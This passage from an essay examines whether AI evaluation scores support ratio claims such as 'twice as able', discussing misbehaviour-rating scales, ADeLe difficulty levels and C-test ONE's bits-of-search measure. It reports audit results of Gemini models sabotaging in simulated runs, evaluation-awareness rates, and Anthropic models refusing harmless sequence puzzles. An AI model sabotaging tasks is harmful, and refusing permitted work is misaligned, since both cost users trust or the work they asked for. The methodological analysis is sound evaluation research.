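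Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Renumbering the levels wouldn't change these shares, so it is meaningful to say that Mythos 5.2 reached this level 1.3 times as often as Opus 5. But the ratio doesn't show that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which is cheema's main complaint about the card.

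In tests with Google DeepMind's audit framework, *Gram* (2026), Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of simulated runs across 17 scenarios that gave them an incentive for sabotage. Like any harm rate, this percentage depends on the scenarios, but its meaning is clear because it is a share of runs.

The share of ratings at or above a single cut-off doesn't show how the ratings are distributed on either side of it. Reporting the share at or above every level does, and it also shows whether the order of two models' averages depends on the numbers assigned to the levels. The table gives invented results for three models on a scale with four levels of misbehaviour.

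| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 or above | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Level 3 or above | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Level 4 | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Average, levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.31 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Average, levels numbered 1, 2, 5, 10 | 1.59 | 1.30 | 1.47 |

B has a smaller share than A at every cut-off, so B's average is lower however the levels are numbered. C has more cases of minor misbehaviour than A but fewer serious ones, so which of them has the lower average depends on the numbering.

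Medians also remain valid when the scale is renumbered, because the middle case stays in the middle. They work well when ratings are spread out but don't detect rare misbehaviour. If a model averages 1.4 on a whole-number scale that starts at 1, at most 40 percent of its transcripts can score above 1, so its median is 1, the same as for a model that never misbehaves. The score that only the worst 1 percent of transcripts exceed is more informative, and it also remains valid after renumbering.

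When an audit puts two models through the same scenarios, an evaluator can make paired comparisons by counting how often the judge scored model A worse than model B, how often it scored B worse, and how often they tied. If A did worse in 12 percent of scenarios, B did worse in 5 percent, and the rest were ties, then A was the worse model 2.4 times as often. This ratio is the same under any numbering that keeps the ratings in the same order, provided the same judge scored both models. But counting pairs ignores how much worse each case was. A model with scores of 1, 1 and 5 does better than one with 2, 2 and 2 in two of three pairs, even though it produced the only serious case.

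System-card passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describe a test of Mythos 5.2 on biological research in which no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. That score doesn't mean the best plan was 30 percent feasible. Judges can sometimes estimate a quantity with natural units instead of choosing a level. The graders in this test also estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5's reports. That is about 1.8 times as long, but nobody did the work without the models, so both figures are guesses.

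## Ability scales built to have a true zero

A few researchers have designed ability scales with a meaningful zero, so that "twice as able" could be literally true. ADeLe, a set of annotated test questions, bases its levels on how rarely people succeed at a task. C-test ONE, a set of sequence puzzles, measures how much searching is needed to find an answer. Neither scale has a maximum. Both are logarithmic, which makes "twice" harder to interpret than it seems.

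### Levels that depend on how rarely people succeed

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, collected 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. They wrote 18 rubrics for what a question can demand, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o then rated every question on each rubric from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high demand). For example, in one classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

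Zhou and colleagues measure a system's ability on one rubric using only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level. They fit a logistic curve to the system's success rate at each level, and the ability score is the level where the curve crosses 50 percent. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, scores 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and solved 62 percent of the questions used to calculate that score. If someone repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, the model's average success rate would fall below 40 percent, but its ability score would still be 4.3.

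Zhou and colleagues caution against latent scales, which researchers infer from the results of many systems at once, because adding new systems can change the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one such scale. An ADeLe ability score, by contrast, comes from one system's answers alone. Zhou and colleagues also argue that an interval scale suits people because nobody has zero ability, but that an absolute zero is possible for AI because a system can have no computing power.

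Zhou and colleagues would like a question at level 6 to demand twice as much as one at level 3, but GPT-4o only sorted the questions into six ordered levels. They argue that researchers usually treat ordinal scales as interval or ratio scales if they have at least five levels, but the number of levels doesn't show whether they are evenly spaced. GPT-4o's levels agreed well with those that human raters settled on, which is evidence about the order of the levels, not their spacing.

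The case for even spacing depends on a rule of thumb that roughly one person in 10^(l − 1) should be able to solve a question at level l. Zhou and colleagues also give another version, in which 95 percent of random groups of 10^l people contain at least one person who can solve it. If p is the share of people who can solve the question, such a group needs about 3 / p people by the rule of three, so the level is about log₁₀(3 / p).

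Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, recalibrated ADeLe. They state the original rule of thumb as

level = log_B(√B / p)

and replace it with

level = −log_B(p)

Here B is the factor by which success becomes rarer at each level. If B is 10, √B is 3.16, so their version of the original rule nearly matches the one with groups of people. The table compares the formulas for B = 10.

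| Formula | 1 in 100 people succeed | 1 in 10,000 succeed | Ratio | Everyone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person in 10^(level − 1) | 3 | 5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| log₁₀(√10 / p) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| −log₁₀(p) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The two questions are 2 levels apart in every row, but the ratio changes because each formula has a different zero. The case for a true zero is strongest for the new formula. It puts a question that everyone can solve at level 0, and no question can be lower because p cannot exceed 1. Under the formula in the top row, a question at level 0 would need ten successes per person. Changing B affects only the unit. For example, reducing B from 10 to 5 multiplies every level by 1.43.

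"Twice the level" then means exactly that the success rate is squared. If 1 in 100 people can solve a question, 1 in 10,000 can solve a question at twice its level, which is the same as the chance that two random people both solve the easier one. Level here measures how rare success is, so a question at twice the level need not take twice as much thought or knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues write instead that doubling the level halves the log odds of success, but this is inconsistent with their own curves. Llama 3.1 405B, with an ability of 4.3, succeeds more than half the time at level 3 and less than half the time at level 6. Doubling the level from 3 to 6 therefore changes its log odds from positive to negative, which halving them could not do.

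### From test-takers to the world population

In the new formula, p is the success rate of everyone alive, but nobody has tested a sample that represents the whole world. Romero and colleagues started from published results on five tests, including the school tests PISA and TIMSS and a public reasoning test called ICAR. They asked language models to convert each success rate into one for the world population. For example, 19 percent of the 15-year-olds in PISA could calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his pace. The models had to estimate the chance that a random person in 2025 could do the same, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health.

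Since the true worldwide rates are unknown, Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave five language models the success rates of one group of test-takers, such as the older ones, and asked them to predict the rates for the full sample. The predictions were off by an average of 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points on ICAR and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, which covers many countries.

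The TIMSS predictions correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, while the groups' own unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83. The language models therefore seem to have made the ranking of the questions less accurate on that test. Extrapolating from schoolchildren to all of humanity is a much bigger step than extrapolating from part of a sample to the rest.

An error of a few percentage points in the estimated success rate matters most for hard questions. If the true rate is 1 percent and the estimate is 4 percent, the level comes out as 1.4 instead of 2 when B is 10. The same error at a true rate of 50 percent changes the level by less than 0.03. A scale meant to compare systems far above the typical person therefore depends most on low success rates, which are the hardest to estimate.

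To find B for one kind of demand, Romero and colleagues plotted the estimated difficulty of the questions, in powers of ten, against the levels the rubrics assigned, and fitted a line to the averages at each level. If the line rises by m per level, B = 10^m. The last column below shows what these values of B imply under the new formula.

| Demand | Estimated B | People who can solve a level-2 question |
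|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 289 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 26 |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | nearly everyone |

By these estimates, level 2 for volume is as rare as level 4.3 for knowledge, so comparing a system's original levels across demands would be misleading. The formula is undefined when B is 1, because it divides by the logarithm of B, which is then zero. Spatial reasoning had a B of about 1. For understanding other minds, the line sloped downwards, so questions at higher levels appeared easier for people. Romero and colleagues attribute this to very few examples at levels 3 and 4.

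Even an accurate B would determine only the scale's unit, not its zero. B comes from the slope of the line, and adding a constant to every difficulty leaves the slope unchanged. The calibration still uses the formula with √10, but the new formula would give the same values of B. The zero depends on the difficulty that the line gives at rubric level 0. Suppose difficulty in powers of ten is 0.7 times the rubric level plus 0.3. Rubric levels 2 and 4 then correspond to difficulties of 1.7 and 3.1, a ratio of about 1.8 instead of 2.

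The zero also depends on who is counted in the world population. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that theirs includes babies and people with cognitive decline. They compare the choice of population to the choice of the metre, which matters little once everyone uses the same one. This is a good defence of the unit but not of the zero. If half the population could never solve any written question, leaving them out would double every success rate and change levels 2 and 4 to 1.7 and 3.7. The harder question's level would then be 2.2 times the easier one's, instead of twice.

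### Difficulty in bits of search

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, measures difficulty without human success rates. He also worked on both ADeLe papers. His C-test ONE consists of sequences that the system has to continue, such as the letter series in IQ tests. The difficulty of a puzzle is the cost of finding a hint that lets a fixed language model, the reference model, continue the sequence correctly:

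difficulty = the lowest value of [−log₂ P(hint) + log₂(tokens used)] among hints that work

P(hint) is the probability that the reference model assigns to the hint's wording, given the start of the sequence. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. The tokens are the ones the reference model produces while working out the continuation.

The formula comes from a search method that the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973. Someone who tries the most likely hints first will need up to about 1 / P(hint) attempts to reach the right one, and each attempt takes some number of tokens. Multiplying the two gives the total number of tokens for the search, and the logarithm of that total is the difficulty in bits.

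Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap Google model, writes the rules behind the sequences. One rule alternates between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, so the sequence starts "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". Each puzzle then has to pass three checks:

1. The rule produces the same sequence when Gemini follows it several times.
2. No rival rule that fits the visible terms but continues differently is nearly as cheap as the intended rule. If one is, the puzzle has to show more terms.
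3. The reference model can continue the sequence correctly with some hint, or with none.

With the small open model Qwen3-14B as the reference, 107 of 151 puzzles passed the first check, 71 passed the first two, and 51 passed all three.

The puzzle about stars and tastes shows 13 terms, only four of them tastes. Given the hint "basic tastes", Qwen3-14B returned to "sweet" after the fourth taste and got the continuation wrong. With "5 basic tastes", it got the next 20 terms right. That hint takes 31.6 bits, and the 1,184 tokens the model used add 10.2, for a difficulty of 41.8 bits, which corresponds to a search of about 4 trillion tokens. This difficulty is an upper limit, because an untried hint that takes fewer bits might also work. Wording matters a good deal, since adding "The" to the start of the hint raises it to 39.5 bits.

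Because checking a hint is much easier than finding one, a weak model can certify puzzles that stronger models fail to solve. The hardest puzzle certified with Qwen3-14B has a difficulty of 380 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest system tested, succeeded in 27 percent of its attempts on the ten puzzles above 190 bits. The scale can therefore measure systems better than today's, although ten puzzles are too few to do so precisely.

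Hernández-Orallo gave the puzzles to twelve systems, three times each, and counted an attempt as correct only if all five requested terms were right. He fitted a logistic curve to each system's success rate against difficulty in bits. A system's ability is the difficulty at which its curve crosses 50 percent, which was 143 bits for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Over the 51 puzzles, difficulty and average success had a rank correlation of −0.79, so the systems generally did worse on puzzles with more bits.

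### A test for a ratio scale

A different reference model gives different numbers of bits, so comparing results under two reference models can test the claim that the scale is a ratio scale. If changing the reference model changes only the unit, a system's abilities x and y under the two models should satisfy y = ax, with the same a for all systems. If it also moves the zero, the relationship is y = ax + b. Hernández-Orallo compares the first case to kelvin and rankine, temperature scales that both start at absolute zero, and the second to Celsius and Fahrenheit.

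He measured the twelve systems' abilities with Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning as reference models. The fitted values of b for the three pairs of reference models were +7, +1 and −3 bits, and all three 95 percent intervals included zero. Forcing the lines through zero barely worsened the fit. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, while Phi-4-reasoning gave about the same numbers as Qwen3-14B.

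Few makers of AI scores put their scales through a test the scales could fail, and this result is encouraging. But the ratio between two particular systems' abilities can still change considerably. Each ability below is the midpoint between the difficulties at which the fitted curve crosses two-thirds and one-third. For a logistic curve, this midpoint is where the curve crosses 50 percent.

| Ability in bits | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
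|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 239 | 152 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 121 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 125 | 98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol divided by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol divided by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The claim "about twice as able as Claude Haiku 4.5" holds up well. The same claim about Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fails under Phi-4-reasoning, and the order of the two weaker systems also changes.

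The test also has little power to detect a wrong zero. It compares only twelve systems, and two of them, small open models, have abilities near zero under every reference model, which pulls the fitted lines towards the origin. Without those two, the intervals for b still include zero, but they are wider and so give weaker evidence that b is zero. Even a narrow interval that includes zero wouldn't establish that b is zero.

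Hernández-Orallo gave the curves a built-in starting point by adding two imaginary puzzles for every real one, each with a difficulty of zero bits and a success rate of 100 percent. He reasoned that any system should solve a puzzle that requires no search. When he left these points out for Qwen3-14B, no ability changed by more than 6 bits. This is reassuring for that model, but the proportionality test depends on all three reference models.

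The imaginary puzzles may matter more for Qwen3-8B, which certified only 32 puzzles, the hardest at 190 bits. The strongest systems scored at least about 80 percent on every group of these puzzles, so GPT-5.6 Sol's ability of 239 bits is an extrapolation beyond the hardest puzzle, as are the abilities of four other systems. The abilities that seem to confirm proportionality at the top of the scale come partly from the curve's shape and starting point.

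Proportional abilities wouldn't prove that the zero is right, either. On the Réaumur temperature scale, water freezes at 0 degrees and boils at 80, so every Celsius reading is 1.25 times the Réaumur one. The two scales pass the proportionality test even though both put zero at the same arbitrary temperature. Three reference models that shared a wrong zero would pass it too.

The difficulties of individual puzzles are not even roughly proportional between reference models. One puzzle's difficulty is 97 bits under Qwen3-14B and another's is 12, so the first looks eight times as difficult. Under Phi-4-reasoning, the first is 12 bits and the second 103. A reference model that happens to recognise a pattern needs no hint, while another needs one, which adds to the bit count. Averaging over dozens of puzzles removes much of this disagreement from the abilities, but it is unreliable to call any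 single puzzle "twice as difficult" as another.

### What twice as many bits means

Each extra bit doubles the number of tokens in the search, so doubling the number of bits squares the token count. A 40-bit puzzle corresponds to about a trillion tokens of search, and an 80-bit puzzle to about a trillion times as many. The gap between two abilities is easier to interpret than their ratio, because 10 extra bits always multiply the token count by 1,024.

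The systems don't carry out these searches. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability of 160 bits corresponds to a search of more than 10^48 tokens, but it had at most 16,000 tokens for each answer. It finds the pattern by some much more efficient method than trying hints in order of their probability under Qwen3-14B. Twice as many bits therefore doesn't mean that a system does twice as much work or would finish a given puzzle in half the time.

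The zero is also partly a convention, for the same reason that the logarithm of a time horizon has only an interval scale. Zero bits corresponds to a search that takes one token. If Hernández-Orallo had counted arithmetic operations instead, each token from Qwen3-14B would count as roughly 28 billion operations, which would add about 35 bits to every difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability would become 195 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 112, so their ratio would fall from 2.1 to 1.7.

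Only the part of the formula that counts tokens has this problem. The hint term is the logarithm of a probability, as in the recalibrated ADeLe formula, and its zero is fixed because no probability can exceed 1. If the reference model can continue a puzzle without help, the hint term is zero in any unit. Leaving out the token count would barely change the correlation between difficulty and success, from −0.79 to −0.78. Hernández-Orallo accepts that leaving it out would be justified for these puzzles, but he keeps it because Levin's theory includes it and because it may matter more in longer tasks. Without it, all the puzzles that need no hint would also be equally difficult.

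### From sequences to other abilities

C-test ONE contains only sequences, which are written in English and draw mostly on Western culture. Many kinds of work involve finding a hidden rule, but they also involve planning, following instructions and noticing mistakes, which these puzzles test much less directly. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step.

Some of the ability estimates combine answers from more than one model. Anthropic's models refused many of the puzzles, perhaps because cryptic sequences look like attempts to get around safety rules. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions in which another model answers after a refusal. That other model seems to have supplied about two-fifths of the replies credited to Claude Fable 5.1, whose ability is estimated at about 140 bits.

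Ten systems also have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and for these the two measures have a correlation of 0.87, with a 95 percent interval from 0.53 to 0.97. This is decent evidence that systems that do well on the sequences tend to do well elsewhere, but it can't support a claim of "twice as able", because moving a scale's zero doesn't change the correlation.
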